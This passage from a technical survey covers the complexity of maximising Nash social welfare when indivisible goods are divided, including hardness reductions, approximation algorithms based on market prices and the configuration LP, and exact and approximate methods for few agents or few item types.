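| Good | Number | Value to node agents | Value to link agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | $0.5103N$ | 1 to every node | 0 |
| Link good | one per link | 0 | 0.6 to its own link |
| Shared good | one per node and link that meet | 1/3 to that node | 0.4 to that link |

The tokens mark the nodes in the cover. A node agent without a token can reach a utility of 1 only by taking all three of its shared goods. A link agent gets 0.6 from its link good and needs one of its two shared goods to reach 1. So if neither end of a link has a token, the two node agents and the link agent cannot all reach 1.

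If a small cover exists, the agents for its nodes take the tokens, and every other node's agent takes that node's three shared goods. Each link has an end in the cover, so the link's agent gets at least one shared good. Every agent has a value of at least 1, and about $0.03N$ link agents have a value of 1.4 because they get both shared goods.

If every cover is large, the nodes without tokens have at least $0.0052N$ links among themselves. Lee checks which single moves would raise the product and shows that some optimal allocation leaves at least one node agent for every three of these links, or about $0.0017N$ agents, with only two shared goods. Each of these agents has a value of 2/3 instead of 1. The good it gave up raises a link agent's value from 1 to at most 1.4, and $\frac23\times1.4\approx0.93$, so the product falls.

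The smallest such network has four nodes, all linked to one another, which gives ten agents. Covering its six links takes at least three nodes. With only two tokens, the best product is 0.93, but it would be 1 if two nodes could cover all the links.

In the full reduction, this loss affects only $0.0017N$ of the $2.5N$ agents. If the link's value for a shared good drops from 0.4 towards 1/3, each loss approaches a factor of 8/9, and the Nash welfare falls by a factor of

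$$\left(\tfrac98\right)^{0.0017/2.5}\approx 1.00008.$$

This makes the problem APX-hard, but doesn't by itself rule out a fast algorithm that always reaches 99.99% of the optimum.

### Raising the barrier to 1.076

Jugal Garg, Martin Hoefer and Kurt Mehlhorn raised the constant to $\sqrt{8/7}\approx1.069$. They reduced from Max-E3-Lin-2, the problem of satisfying as many equations as possible when each equation fixes the sum of three variables modulo 2. Johan Håstad had shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which almost all the equations can be satisfied at once from systems in which barely more than half can.

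Viswanathan (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP*, raised the constant again, to $\sqrt[3]{81/65}\approx1.076$, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. The core of the proof is a *dictator test*, an allocation problem whose optimum is high only if a single hidden choice decides who gets what.

The test has $3^R$ agents, one for every string of $R$ symbols from {0, 1, 2}. There are two large goods for every three agents, and everyone values them far above everything else. A good allocation therefore gives each large good to a different agent, leaving a third of the agents with only small goods. Exactly four agents want each small good. They are $x$, $y$, $x+y$ and $x+2y$, where $x$ and $y$ are strings picked at random and addition is position by position modulo 3. For $x=1201$ and $y=0212$, the other two strings are 1110 and 1022.

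In every position, at least one of the four strings has a 0, because either $y$ has a 0 there or $x$, $x+y$ and $x+2y$ run through all three symbols. Now choose one position, called the "dictator". If the agents without a large good are exactly those with a 0 in that position, then for each small good, at least one of these agents wants it. All the small goods can therefore go to these agents, who can share the value equally.

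Now suppose that no single position has much influence on who gets a large good. A theorem by Elchanan Mossel shows that the four agents who want a small good are then almost like four agents picked independently at random. Each has a large good with probability 2/3, so all four have one with probability $(2/3)^4=16/81$. In that case the small good is wasted, because it adds almost nothing to the utility of an agent who has a large good. The agents without a large good therefore get at most 65/81 of the value of the small goods, which lowers their average utility by a factor of at least 81/65. Since they make up a third of the agents, the Nash welfare falls by a factor of at least $(81/65)^{1/3}$.

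Strings over any prime number $p$ of symbols give a similar test, in which $p+1$ agents want each small good and a fraction $1/p$ of the agents go without a large one. The factor is then

$$\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac1p\right)^{p+1}\right)^{-1/p}.$$

With $p=2$ the factor is $\sqrt{8/7}$, the earlier constant. It rises to 1.076 at $p=3$ and drops to 1.063 at $p=5$. Viswanathan uses three symbols because that gives the largest factor.

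The test alone doesn't prove hardness, because choosing one position obviously works. The hardness comes from connecting many copies of the test through the Unique Games problem. In this problem, each node of a network must receive one of $R$ labels, and each link has a rule that pairs every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. If some labelling satisfies all the rules, it is easy to find, because choosing a label for one node forces the labels of all the nodes connected to it. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard once a few rules may fail. His conjecture states that, for any small $\delta$ and a large enough number of labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which almost all the rules can hold at once from those in which no labelling satisfies even a fraction $\delta$ of them.

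Viswanathan's network has two sides, and every link joins one side to the other. Each node on one side becomes a copy of the test, and the node's label is the dictating position. Each small good belongs to a node on the other side. The four agents who want it come from the copies of that node's neighbours, with their positions rearranged to follow the rules on the links. A good labelling therefore gives consistent dictators, which waste almost none of the small goods. When no labelling satisfies many rules, no allocation can waste noticeably less than 16/81 of the small goods, because such an allocation would depend on a few influential positions, and using those positions as labels would satisfy too many rules.

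### The conjecture is now a theorem

In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by an unreleased model. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, the proof gives a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to Unique Games for every fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ below 1/2. Some labelling satisfies at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules if the formula is satisfiable, and no labelling satisfies more than a fraction $\delta$ if it is not. Xie (2026) reports in *What the Machine Invented* that a formal proof in the proof checker Lean covers the full statement in 475 files. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Mathocalypse* that many complexity theorists had doubted that the conjecture was true.

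The hardness result for the factor of 1.076 therefore now depends only on P ≠ NP. Viswanathan's proof uses a slightly different form of the conjecture, in which almost all nodes on one side have every rule satisfied, but that form is equivalent to Khot's. Other hardness results no longer need to assume the conjecture either. In *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026) had assumed it to prove a limit on approximating Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They note that the new proof removes the assumption.

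The hard instances are enormous. Xie describes the number of labels in OpenAI's reduction as growing like a tower of exponentials as the noise it tolerates shrinks, and Viswanathan needs $3^R$ agents for each node of a network with $R$ labels. The bound shows that no fast algorithm can guarantee 93% of the optimum on every instance, but it gives no reason to expect difficulty with small instances, such as four brothers dividing their furniture.

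### Why cutting up the goods gives a useless comparison

An approximation algorithm must compare its allocation with an optimum that it cannot compute. The usual substitute is the optimum of a *relaxation*, an easier problem whose optimum is at least as high. The obvious relaxation lets agents receive fractions of goods and maximises the same sum of logarithms. Eisenberg and Gale's 1959 convex program solves this version, as Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav explain in *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026).

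This *assignment relaxation* can greatly overestimate the optimum when one good is worth much more than the rest. Suppose Ann and Bob both value a house at 10,000 and a lamp at 1. If they could divide the house, each could have 5,000.5, which would also be the Nash welfare. With whole goods, the best allocation gives one of them the house and the other the lamp, for a Nash welfare of $\sqrt{10{,}000\times1}=100$. The relaxation is about 50 times too high, so comparing this allocation with it cannot show that the allocation is close to optimal. The ratio grows without limit as the house becomes more valuable, so the relaxation's *integrality gap*, the worst ratio between its value and the true optimum, is infinite.

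### Prices

Richard Cole and Vasilis Gkatzelis solved this problem in 2015 with a market. Each agent has one dollar and spends it only on the goods that give them the most value per dollar. Ordinarily, the prices at which everything sells give the same solution as the assignment relaxation. Cole and Gkatzelis added a rule that buyers together may spend at most one dollar on any good. In the example, one dollar goes to the lamp, so its price is 1. The other goes to the house, whose price must be 10,000 because both goods must offer the same value per dollar. That dollar buys one ten-thousandth of the house, and the rest stays unsold.

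These prices give an upper bound on what any allocation of whole goods can achieve. Rescale each agent's values so that their best value per dollar is 1, which does not change the ranking of allocations. Nobody then values a good above its price. If $h$ goods cost more than a dollar, agents spend $h$ of the $n$ dollars on them, so the cheaper goods cost $n-h$ dollars in total. An agent who receives $k$ expensive goods and cheap goods with total price $r$ has a utility of at most $(k+r)$ times the product of those expensive goods' prices. Across all agents, the numbers $k+r$ add up to at most $h+(n-h)=n$, so their average is at most 1, and so is their product. The Nash product is therefore at most the product of all prices above a dollar. For the house and the lamp, this bound is 10,000, which equals the optimum.

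Cole and Gkatzelis then converted the market outcome into an allocation of whole goods, and proved a factor of $2e^{1/e}\approx2.889$. This was the first constant factor for the problem, and it guarantees about 35% of the optimum. In 2016 Nima Anari, Shayan Oveis Gharan, Amin Saberi and Mohit Singh reached a factor of $e\approx2.718$ using polynomials instead. Around the same time, Cole, Gkatzelis and five others showed that the original market algorithm achieves a factor of exactly 2, which is better than the first analysis had proved.

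In 2018 Siddharth Barman, Sanath Kumar Krishnamurthy and Rohit Vaish achieved a factor of $e^{1/e}\approx1.445$ with an algorithm that never divides a good. It keeps a price on every good and gives agents only goods with the best value per dollar for them. Agents' values can then be rescaled so that each agent values the goods they receive at their prices and no good above its price. With this scaling, the optimum is no higher than it would be if everyone valued every good at its price. The algorithm moves goods between agents and raises prices until the bundles are nearly EF1 when measured by price, so it loses at most what an EF1 allocation can lose when all agents have the same values, apart from a small rounding error.

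The loss for EF1 allocations can be much larger than the 1.061 for EFX allocations. Suppose three heirs agree on the values of two expensive houses and a pile of trinkets. Each takes a third of the trinkets, and two of them also take a house. This allocation is EF1, because any two heirs' shares are equal once the houses are removed. But giving all the trinkets to the third heir would triple that heir's utility while barely reducing the other two's, so the Nash welfare would rise by a factor of about $\sqrt[3]{3}\approx1.442$.

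More generally, if a fraction $t$ of the agents have no large good, giving all the trinkets to them raises the Nash welfare by a factor of $(1/t)^t$. This factor is largest at $t=1/e$, about 37% of the agents, where it equals $e^{1/e}\approx1.4447$. When valuations are identical, the optimal Nash welfare is at most this many times that of any EF1 allocation.

### Mixing bundles instead of cutting goods

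A second route to the same factor uses a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The *configuration LP* has a variable $y_{i,S}$ for every agent $i$ and every bundle $S$, which acts as the probability that $i$ receives exactly $S$:

$$\max\ \frac1n\sum_i\sum_S y_{i,S}\ln v_i(S)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_S y_{i,S}=1\ \text{ for each agent } i,\qquad \sum_i\sum_{S\ni g}y_{i,S}=1\ \text{ for each good } g.$$

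The first constraint requires that each agent get one bundle on average, and the second requires that each good be handed out once on average. For the house and the lamp, Ann and Bob each get the house with probability 1/2 and the lamp with probability 1/2. The objective is $\frac12\ln10{,}000+\frac12\ln1=\ln100$, which matches the true optimum. The configuration LP uses half the logarithm of the whole house's value, whereas the assignment relaxation uses the logarithm of half that value, so a single valuable good does not distort the configuration LP.

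The program has $2^m$ variables for each agent, too many to write down. In 2025, Yuda Feng and Shi Li showed how to find a solution within $\ln(1+\varepsilon)$ of the optimum in polynomial time by listing only the bundles with positive probability.

Feng and Li then turn these probabilities into an actual allocation, using a method that David Shmoys and Éva Tardos devised for scheduling. Drawing a bundle for each agent separately would not work, because two agents might both draw the house.

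1. For each agent $i$ and good $g$, add up the probabilities of all the agent's bundles that contain $g$. Call the total $x_{ig}$.
2. Line up the goods for each agent from the most to the least valuable, give each good a length of $x_{ig}$, and cut the line into blocks of length 1.
3. Match the goods to blocks at random, so that every good goes to one block, no block gets more than one good, and agent $i$ receives $g$ with probability exactly $x_{ig}$. This is always possible, because the fractions form a mixture of whole matchings.

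Suppose the three heirs are dividing two houses and 300 identical trinkets. In the LP solution, each heir gets the first house, the second house or all the trinkets, each with probability 1/3, so every $x_{ig}$ is 1/3. An heir's first block contains a third of each house and a third of one trinket, and every later block contains only trinkets. The rounding gives the houses to two different heirs, but it gives every heir about 100 trinkets, even though the heir without a house should get all 300.

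In the LP objective, each heir's chance of getting the trinkets contributes $\frac13\ln300$, but after rounding it contributes only about $\frac13\ln100$. The loss is $\frac13\ln3\approx0.366$, the logarithm of the $\sqrt[3]{3}$ above.

Feng and Li proved that the loss per agent is at most $1/e\approx0.368$. As *A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare* recounts, the proof considers $\Delta$ copies of a single agent and $\Delta x_{ig}$ copies of each good. The LP solution corresponds to giving bundle $S$ to $\Delta y_{i,S}$ of the agent's copies, and the rounded solution corresponds to dealing out the goods block by block, one to each copy. This dealing produces an EF1 allocation among agents with identical valuations, so the worst case is the one already calculated, a factor of $e^{1/e}$ in the geometric mean, or $1/e$ in the average logarithm.

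Averaging over all agents shows that the expected logarithm of the Nash welfare is within $1/e$ of the LP's value. The exponential function is convex, so the expected Nash welfare is within a factor of $e^{1/e}$ of the optimum, apart from the small error in solving the LP.

The method also works when agents have unequal entitlements, according to the survey of known approximation factors in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). An earlier algorithm for that case had an approximation factor that could grow with the number of agents.

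### Beating $e^{1/e}$

The factor stayed at $e^{1/e}$ for eight years until Viswanathan improved it in July 2026, also with the configuration LP. The improvement starts from the fact that an agent loses the full $1/e$ only if some goods are far more valuable to the agent than all the others and the agent's probabilities of getting these large goods add up to $1-1/e$, about 63%. Viswanathan calls such an agent *well-behaved*.

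If a constant fraction of the agents are far from well-behaved, Feng and Li's rounding already loses less than $1/e$ on average and needs no change. If almost all agents are well-behaved but disagree about which goods are large, the algorithm shifts part of a good from an agent who considers it small to one who considers it large. The first agent loses little, and the second gains a lot.

In the remaining case, almost everyone agrees on which goods are large, as the three heirs do. The algorithm allocates the large goods first and the small ones afterwards. It takes the share of small goods from agents who received a large one and gives much of it to those who did not. Under the simplest version of this rule, the heir without a house would get about 167 of the 300 trinkets instead of 100, which cuts the loss from a factor of 1.442 to about 1.216.

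In general, the first step needs a form of *dependent rounding*, which randomly rounds a fractional assignment so that each agent keeps the right probability of getting each good, but the outcomes are negatively correlated. When some agents get large goods, others become less likely to, so plenty of agents remain to take over the small goods.

The difficulty is that agents may agree only approximately about values, and a good that most agents consider large may be small to a few. Earlier work on *budgeted allocation*, where each agent's value counts only up to a budget, removed such agents and goods from the problem. That is impossible here, because a single agent with nothing makes the product of the agents' values zero. Viswanathan's version of the rounding therefore stops partway, when most agents have either nearly a whole large good or almost none, and redistributes the small goods in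 proportion.

Viswanathan proved that the factor drops by some positive constant, but the theorem gives no value for it. The configuration LP can therefore give a factor below $e^{1/e}$ when all agents have equal entitlements, whereas the older market relaxation cannot, because its integrality gap is at least $e^{1/e}$. With unequal entitlements, the configuration LP's own gap is $e^{1/e}$, so a better analysis of the same program cannot improve the factor.

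### Exact solvers

The solver of Caragiannis and colleagues that handled 50 people and 150 goods in under thirty seconds is an integer program built around Spliddit's 1,000-point format, in which every utility is a whole number between 0 and 1,000. The program has a yes-or-no variable for every agent and good, and a number $W_i$ that stands for the logarithm of agent $i$'s utility $u_i$. It maximises $\sum_i W_i$ subject to

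$$W_i\le \ln k+\bigl(\ln(k+1)-\ln k\bigr)(u_i-k)\qquad\text{for } k=1,3,5,\dots,999.$$

Each constraint is a straight line through two neighbouring points on the logarithm curve, at $k$ and $k+1$. The curve bends downwards, so the line lies above it everywhere outside that interval. Using only odd values of $k$ halves the number of constraints, and each whole number from 1 to 1,000 is then an endpoint of exactly one interval. The lowest line therefore equals the logarithm at every possible positive utility, so the program is linear but still exact. For 50 people and 150 goods, it has 7,500 yes-or-no variables and 25,000 of these constraints.

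A standard solver searches the possible allocations and discards groups of them when an upper bound shows that they cannot contain the optimum. It computes these bounds by letting goods be divided, a version of the assignment relaxation. The bounds should therefore be weakest, and the search slowest, when a few goods dominate, as the house does. For an inheritance or a house share, an exact solver is still a better choice than an algorithm that guarantees 69% of the optimum.

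### The remaining gap

The threshold for additive goods lies somewhere between 1.076 and just under 1.445, so nobody knows whether a fast algorithm could guarantee, say, 80% or 90% of the optimum. The task is harder for *submodular* valuations, under which each extra good is worth less the more an agent already has. Chen, Feng and colleagues list a result by Garg, Kulkarni and Kulkarni that any factor below $e/(e-1)\approx1.58$ is NP-hard to guarantee for such valuations, even when all agents agree on the values. Fast algorithms for additive goods already guarantee a better factor.

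The worst known integrality gap of the configuration LP for equal entitlements is $2^{1/4}\approx1.189$. A better rounding might therefore bring the factor down towards 1.189, which would guarantee 84% of the optimum. An analysis that compares an algorithm only with this LP cannot prove a factor below that. If the true threshold is closer to 1.076, proving it will take a tighter relaxation or a different kind of argument.

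## Does it help if there are few agents, or few kinds of item?

The instances used to prove the 1.076 hardness bound have very many agents. If the number of agents is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the maximum Nash welfare, and it can find the exact optimum when the values are not too large. The exact problem is still NP-hard in general, even for two agents who agree on the value of every item, because that case includes PARTITION. Having few kinds of item helps in a similar way, even with many agents.

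### A table of totals

When Ann and Bob agree on the values, Ann's total determines Bob's, so the algorithm only needs to list the totals Ann can reach. When they disagree, it must also store, for each of these totals, the highest total Bob can get. This algorithm is a *dynamic program*, which solves a large problem using stored solutions of smaller ones.

Suppose three goods are worth 6, 3 and 3 to Ann and 4, 4 and 1 to Bob. The algorithm takes the goods in order. For every division stored so far, it tries giving the next good to Ann and then to Bob. The table shows Bob's best total after each step.

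| Ann's total | After good 1 | After good 2 | After good 3 | Final product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | – | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 30 |
| 9 | – | 0 | 4 | **36** |
| 12 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The best product is 36, where Ann gets the first and third goods and Bob gets the second.

The algorithm saves work by discarding some divisions. Ann can reach a total of 6 by taking the first good, which leaves Bob with 5, or by taking the other two, which leaves him with 4. The table keeps only the first division, because any split of further goods would add the same amounts to both, so the second could never overtake it.

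For $n$ agents, the table has a row for every combination of totals for $n-1$ of them, and each row stores the best total for the last agent. If $V$ is the largest value that any agent puts on all the goods together, there are at most $(V+1)^{n-1}$ rows. Each of the $m$ goods can go to $n$ people, so the running time is about

$$m\cdot n\cdot V^{\,n-1}.$$

If the four brothers each divide 1,000 points among the thirty pieces of furniture, as on Spliddit, this takes about 120 billion steps. A computer that does a billion steps a second needs two minutes, compared with 36 years for brute force. With a fifth brother, it would need about 42 hours and a table with a trillion rows. The integer program of Caragiannis and colleagues is therefore better for larger groups, although it has no comparable worst-case guarantee.

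When the number of agents is fixed, an algorithm can find a Nash-optimal allocation in pseudo-polynomial time, even if there are more goods than agents. The 3-PARTITION proof that no such algorithm exists in general applies only when the number of agents is part of the input.

### Rounding the totals

When the values have twenty digits, the table can have as many rows as there are bundles. To keep it small, the algorithm rounds Ann's possible totals by sorting them into buckets, where the largest total in a bucket is at most $1+\varepsilon/(2m)$ times the smallest. In each bucket it keeps only the division that is best for Bob. A total of zero has its own bucket, because no positive number is within a constant factor of zero.

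With thirty goods and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a bucket that starts at 600,000 ends at 600,100. If one division gives Ann 600,020 and Bob 400,000, and another gives Ann 600,070 and Bob 399,000, the algorithm drops the second. Ann may lose up to one part in 6,000 at this step. Goods that she receives later add their exact value, which can only shrink the relative error she already has. Over $m$ goods, her total therefore falls short by a factor of at most

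$$\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{2m}\right)^m\le e^{\varepsilon/2}\le 1+\varepsilon .$$

The number of buckets grows with the number of digits in the values, not with the values themselves. With two agents, thirty goods, twenty-digit totals and one per cent accuracy, there are about 276,000 buckets, while the exact table could need a billion rows.

This makes the method an FPTAS for any fixed number of agents. Nguyen, Nguyen, Roos and Rothe published the first one in 2014, for agents with equal entitlements, and Garg and colleagues extended it to unequal entitlements. Their version sorts all $n$ totals into buckets and takes on the order of $mK^{2n}$ steps, where the number of buckets $K$ is proportional to $m/\varepsilon$ times the number of digits.

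The extension is easy because the algorithm uses the entitlements only after the table is complete. The objective is a weighted geometric mean, whose exponents add up to 1. If every agent gets at least a fraction $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of their utility in the optimum, the weighted mean is also at least that fraction of its optimal value, whatever the weights. In the example above, if Bob is entitled to twice as much as Ann, the algorithm picks the row with the largest product of Ann's total and the square of Bob's. The row with totals 3 and 8 has the largest product, 192, against 150 for 6 and 5 and 144 for 9 and 4, so Ann gets only the third good.

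An allocation within one per cent of the optimum may still fail EF1. For agents with identical valuations and unequal entitlements, the published version of the paper by Garg and colleagues includes an algorithm that finds an allocation close to the optimum with the same weighted fairness guarantee.

### Can the number of agents leave the exponent?

The time needed to fill the exact table is polynomial in $m$ and $V$ for each fixed $n$, but the exponent grows with $n$. *Parameterised complexity* is the branch of complexity theory that studies when such growth can be avoided. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in a parameter $k$ if an algorithm solves it in time $f(k)\cdot N^c$, where $N$ is the length of the input, $c$ is a constant and $f$ can be any computable function. When $k=10$ and $N=1{,}000$, an algorithm that runs in time $2^kN$ takes about a million steps, while one that runs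 in time $N^k$ takes $10^{30}$.

The standard evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable is a reduction from CLIQUE, the problem of finding $k$ nodes in a network, all linked to one another. Problems at least as hard as CLIQUE in this sense are *W[1]-hard*. Most complexity theorists believe that CLIQUE is not fixed-parameter tractable, an assumption they write as FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, compares the role of this assumption in the field to that of P ≠ NP.

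The exponent has to grow with $n$, because an algorithm that ran in time $f(n)$ times a fixed power of $m$ and $V$ would make CLIQUE fixed-parameter tractable. Klaus Jansen, Stefan Kratsch, Dániel Marx and Ildikó Schlotter proved that deciding whether items fit into $n$ boxes of capacity $B$ is W[1]-hard when parameterized by $n$, even if the sizes are written in unary. To turn this into a Nash welfare problem, add items of size 1 until the sizes add up to $nB$, and let $n$ agents value every item at its size. The maximum Nash welfare equals $B$ exactly when the original items fit.

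The same four researchers proved a sharper bound, that the exponent must grow almost in proportion to $n$, but they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the bound now needs a new proof. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain. The W[1]-hardness result is unaffected, because the hypothesis was known to imply FPT ≠ W[1] but not the other way round.

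Two other assumptions can replace the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues return to Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's 1990 conjecture that no algorithm for satisfiability runs in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ on formulas of length $L$, for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. The new algorithms are slower than that, so the conjecture may still be true. Many old bounds still hold under it, with slightly smaller exponents. For example, a bound that ruled out $2^{o(k)}$ now rules out $2^{O(k^{1-\varepsilon})}$. Molter shows that many other bounds follow from FPT ≠ W[1] alone, sometimes with the original exponent, as long as one can compute how large an instance must be before the forbidden speedup reaches a given size.

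None of this speeds up any calculation in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

Having few goods helps more than having few agents. Jain and Vaish (2023), in *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare under Two-Sided Preferences*, study workers and firms that value each other. Dividing goods is the special case in which the workers (the goods) value every firm (agent) equally. For $m$ goods, their exact algorithm takes $3^m$ steps times a polynomial factor. It adds agents one at a time and stores, for each set of goods, the best product that the agents so far can achieve with that set. To add an agent, it tries every way of splitting each set between the new agent and the others. Each good is then with the new agent, with the others or outside the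 set, which gives $3^m$ cases. This number does not depend on the size of the values. It is about 3.5 billion for twenty goods and about 200 trillion for thirty.

### Many copies of a few kinds of item

Suppose a school district has 40,000 laptops, 25,000 tablets and 90,000 headsets to share among its schools. These 155,000 goods fall into only three *item types*, because items of the same kind are interchangeable. Two schools are of the same *agent type* if they agree on the value of every item.

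The exact problem is easy when there are few item types and a moderate number of copies of each, even if agents value the items differently. The layered method that Garg and colleagues used for identical agents still works if each link carries its own agent's value for the bundle. With three types of ten goods each, every layer has $11^3=1{,}331$ points, and there are fewer than 300,000 links between one layer and the next.

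With $q$ types and $m$ goods, each layer has up to $(m+1)^q$ points, which is polynomial in $m$ when $q$ is fixed. But an instance can be described by giving only the number of copies of each type, and 155,000 takes just six digits to write. A twenty-digit number of copies barely lengthens the description, but the method would then have far too many points to compute. The method is therefore pseudo-polynomial in the numbers of copies, just as the table of totals is in the values.

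Nguyen and Elbassioni (2026), in *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting*, work out what remains possible when algorithms must be polynomial in this short description. They treat the whole family of *$p$-means*,

$$\left(\frac1n\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s utility. The case $p=1$ is the average utility. As $p$ approaches 0 the formula approaches the Nash welfare, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the smallest utility. The table shows the difficulty of finding an exact optimum when there can be any number of agent types.

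| Item types | Nash welfare | Smallest utility | Other $p$-means, $p<1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| 2 | open | polynomial | NP-hard |
| 3 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Maximizing Nash welfare is trivial with one item type. If agent $i$ values each copy at $a_i$ and gets $x_i$ copies, the product is $\prod_i a_i\cdot\prod_i x_i$. The division affects only the second factor, so the most even division is best. For example, ten identical tickets are split 4, 3 and 3 among three people, even if one of them values a ticket a hundred times as much as the others do.

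With two item types, the complexity is open only for Nash welfare. Rescaling an agent's values doesn't change the Nash optimum, so only the ratio of the agent's two values matters. Under the other finite $p$-means the scale matters too, so a hardness reduction can use two numbers per agent. Nobody knows whether a reduction can work with the ratio alone.

### Why three item types are already hard

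An earlier hardness proof by Nguyen, Elbassioni and Rothe needed seven item types. Nguyen and Elbassioni lower this to three, and their instances list every agent individually, so the hardness doesn't depend on having a very large number of agents. They reduce from the version of PARTITION in which exactly half of the whole numbers in a list must add up to half the total.

For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the answer is yes, because 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both equal 5, half the total of 10. The reduction creates one agent for each number, along with the following items, where $L$ is a very large number, here about 107 million.

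| Item type | Copies | Value to the agent with number $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17 | $(L-a)/11$ |
| Bonus | 5 | $(L-a)/11+1$ |
| Other | 24 | $L\,e^{-a/L}/12$ |

Eleven plain or bonus items make a full load, and so do twelve of the other type. A full load is worth about $L$ to every agent, and the supply is exactly four loads. Because $L$ is so large, any allocation that gives somebody more or less than one load loses more than the small differences between agents can make up. Since 11 and 12 have no common factor, no mix of the two kinds adds up to exactly one load. Two agents therefore get eleven plain or bonus items each, and the other two get twelve items of the other type each.

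The only remaining choice is which pair gets the plain and bonus items. Let $W$ be the sum of the pair's numbers. The pair's total utility is $2L-W+5$, since each bonus item adds 1. This changes the logarithm of the product by $(5-W)/L$, up to a tiny correction. The other two agents lower it by exactly $(10-W)/L$. The total change is therefore $-5/L$, up to the same correction, whichever pair is chosen.

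The outcome now depends only on the tiny correction. Because the logarithm is concave, the product for a given total is largest when both members of the pair have the same utility, and the correction disappears only when both have exactly $L$. This happens only if $W=5$ and each member gets as many bonus items as their number. The agents with 1 and 4 can take one and four bonus items, or the agents with 2 and 3 can take two and three. If no half of the list had the right sum, no allocation could reach this product.

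The same construction works for any list, and the numbers of copies grow with the total. The value $e^{-a/L}$ is irrational, so the actual proof replaces it with a fraction close enough to preserve the gap between yes and no instances.

In the example, choosing the wrong pair reduces the Nash product by less than one part in $10^{16}$. The proof establishes only ordinary NP-hardness, and an approximation algorithm does not need to detect differences this small.

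### Approximation with few types

Nguyen and Elbassioni give an FPTAS for any fixed number of item types. It allows any number of agent types and huge numbers of items and agents. With so many agents, the algorithm can't write out the allocation agent by agent, so it has to work with groups of agents.

An averaging argument makes this possible. Suppose one agent holds 5 laptops and 2 tablets, and another of the same type holds 1 laptop and 4 tablets. Both laptop counts are odd and both tablet counts are even, so the averages are whole numbers, and the agents can have 3 laptops and 3 tablets each. Each agent's utility is now the average of the previous two, so the product of utilities is at least as large. Repeating this leaves at most one bundle per agent type for each pattern of odd and even counts. With $q$ item types there are $2^q$ patterns, so some optimum uses at most $2^q$ different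 bundles per agent type.

The algorithm then divides the agents of each type into blocks whose sizes are powers of two. With three item types, it needs at most 160 blocks for a million agents of one type, which is enough to reproduce any division of those agents among eight bundles. It uses a dynamic program to assign a rounded bundle to each block while tracking the remaining supply, which is also rounded. Because of the rounding, it can give out slightly more items than exist. If so, it takes the excess from a block whose agents hold many copies of the item, so each agent loses only a small fraction of their copies.

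The running time is polynomial, but the exponents grow with the square of the number of item types. For three types, the bound contains a factor of $1/\eta^{15}$, where $\eta$ is at most a quarter of the permitted error. If the permitted error is one per cent, this factor alone is more than $10^{39}$. The theorem settles the complexity of the problem, but a school district would do better by solving an integer program.

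By contrast, if the agents are identical but the number of item types can grow, a reduction from 3-PARTITION shows that no FPTAS exists unless P equals NP. So a near-optimal allocation is easier to compute for many different agents who share three kinds of item than for many identical agents who share many kinds.

A PTAS is still possible for identical agents, and Garg and colleagues asked whether the problem becomes harder with two types of agent. If agents have equal entitlements, a PTAS exists for any fixed number of agent types. Nguyen, Elbassioni and Rothe proved this for Nash welfare, and the 2026 paper extends it to the other finite $p$-means with $p<1$, even when the numbers of agents and items are both huge. Neither result covers arbitrary entitlements.

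### Few agents and few item types together

If the number of agents $n$ and the number of item types $q$ are both fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an exact Nash optimum, however many copies of the items there are. An allocation is a list of $n\times q$ whole numbers, which give how many copies of each type each agent receives. The geometric mean of the utilities is a concave function of these numbers, so the allocations whose product of utilities is at least some target $t$ are the whole-number points of a convex region. Leonid Khachiyan and Lorant Porkolab proved in 2000 that, when the number of unknowns is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a whole-number point in such a region or show that there is none. A binary search over $t$ then finds the optimum.

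Research on envy-freeness had already found that this combination helps. In *Complexity of Efficient and Envy-Free Resource Allocation*, Bliem, Bredereck and Niedermeier (2016) studied the problem of finding an allocation that is both Pareto efficient and fully envy-free, or determining that none exists. They found that having few agents or few distinct values does little on its own, but when both are small and valuations are additive, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable. This is because $n$ agents who use $z$ different values can distinguish at most $z^n$ item types. For example, three heirs who rate each item from one to five can produce at most 125 types, however many items they inherit.

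Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues later proved that the same envy-free problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents plus the number of item types, even when the values and the numbers of copies have many digits. Nguyen and Rothe (2020), in *Approximate Pareto Set for Fair and Efficient Allocation*, required only few types of agent or few types of item, but their algorithms are approximate. They produce a short list of allocations that together come close to every achievable trade-off between the smallest utility and the sum of utilities.

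## When are there so few goods that the optimum is easy?

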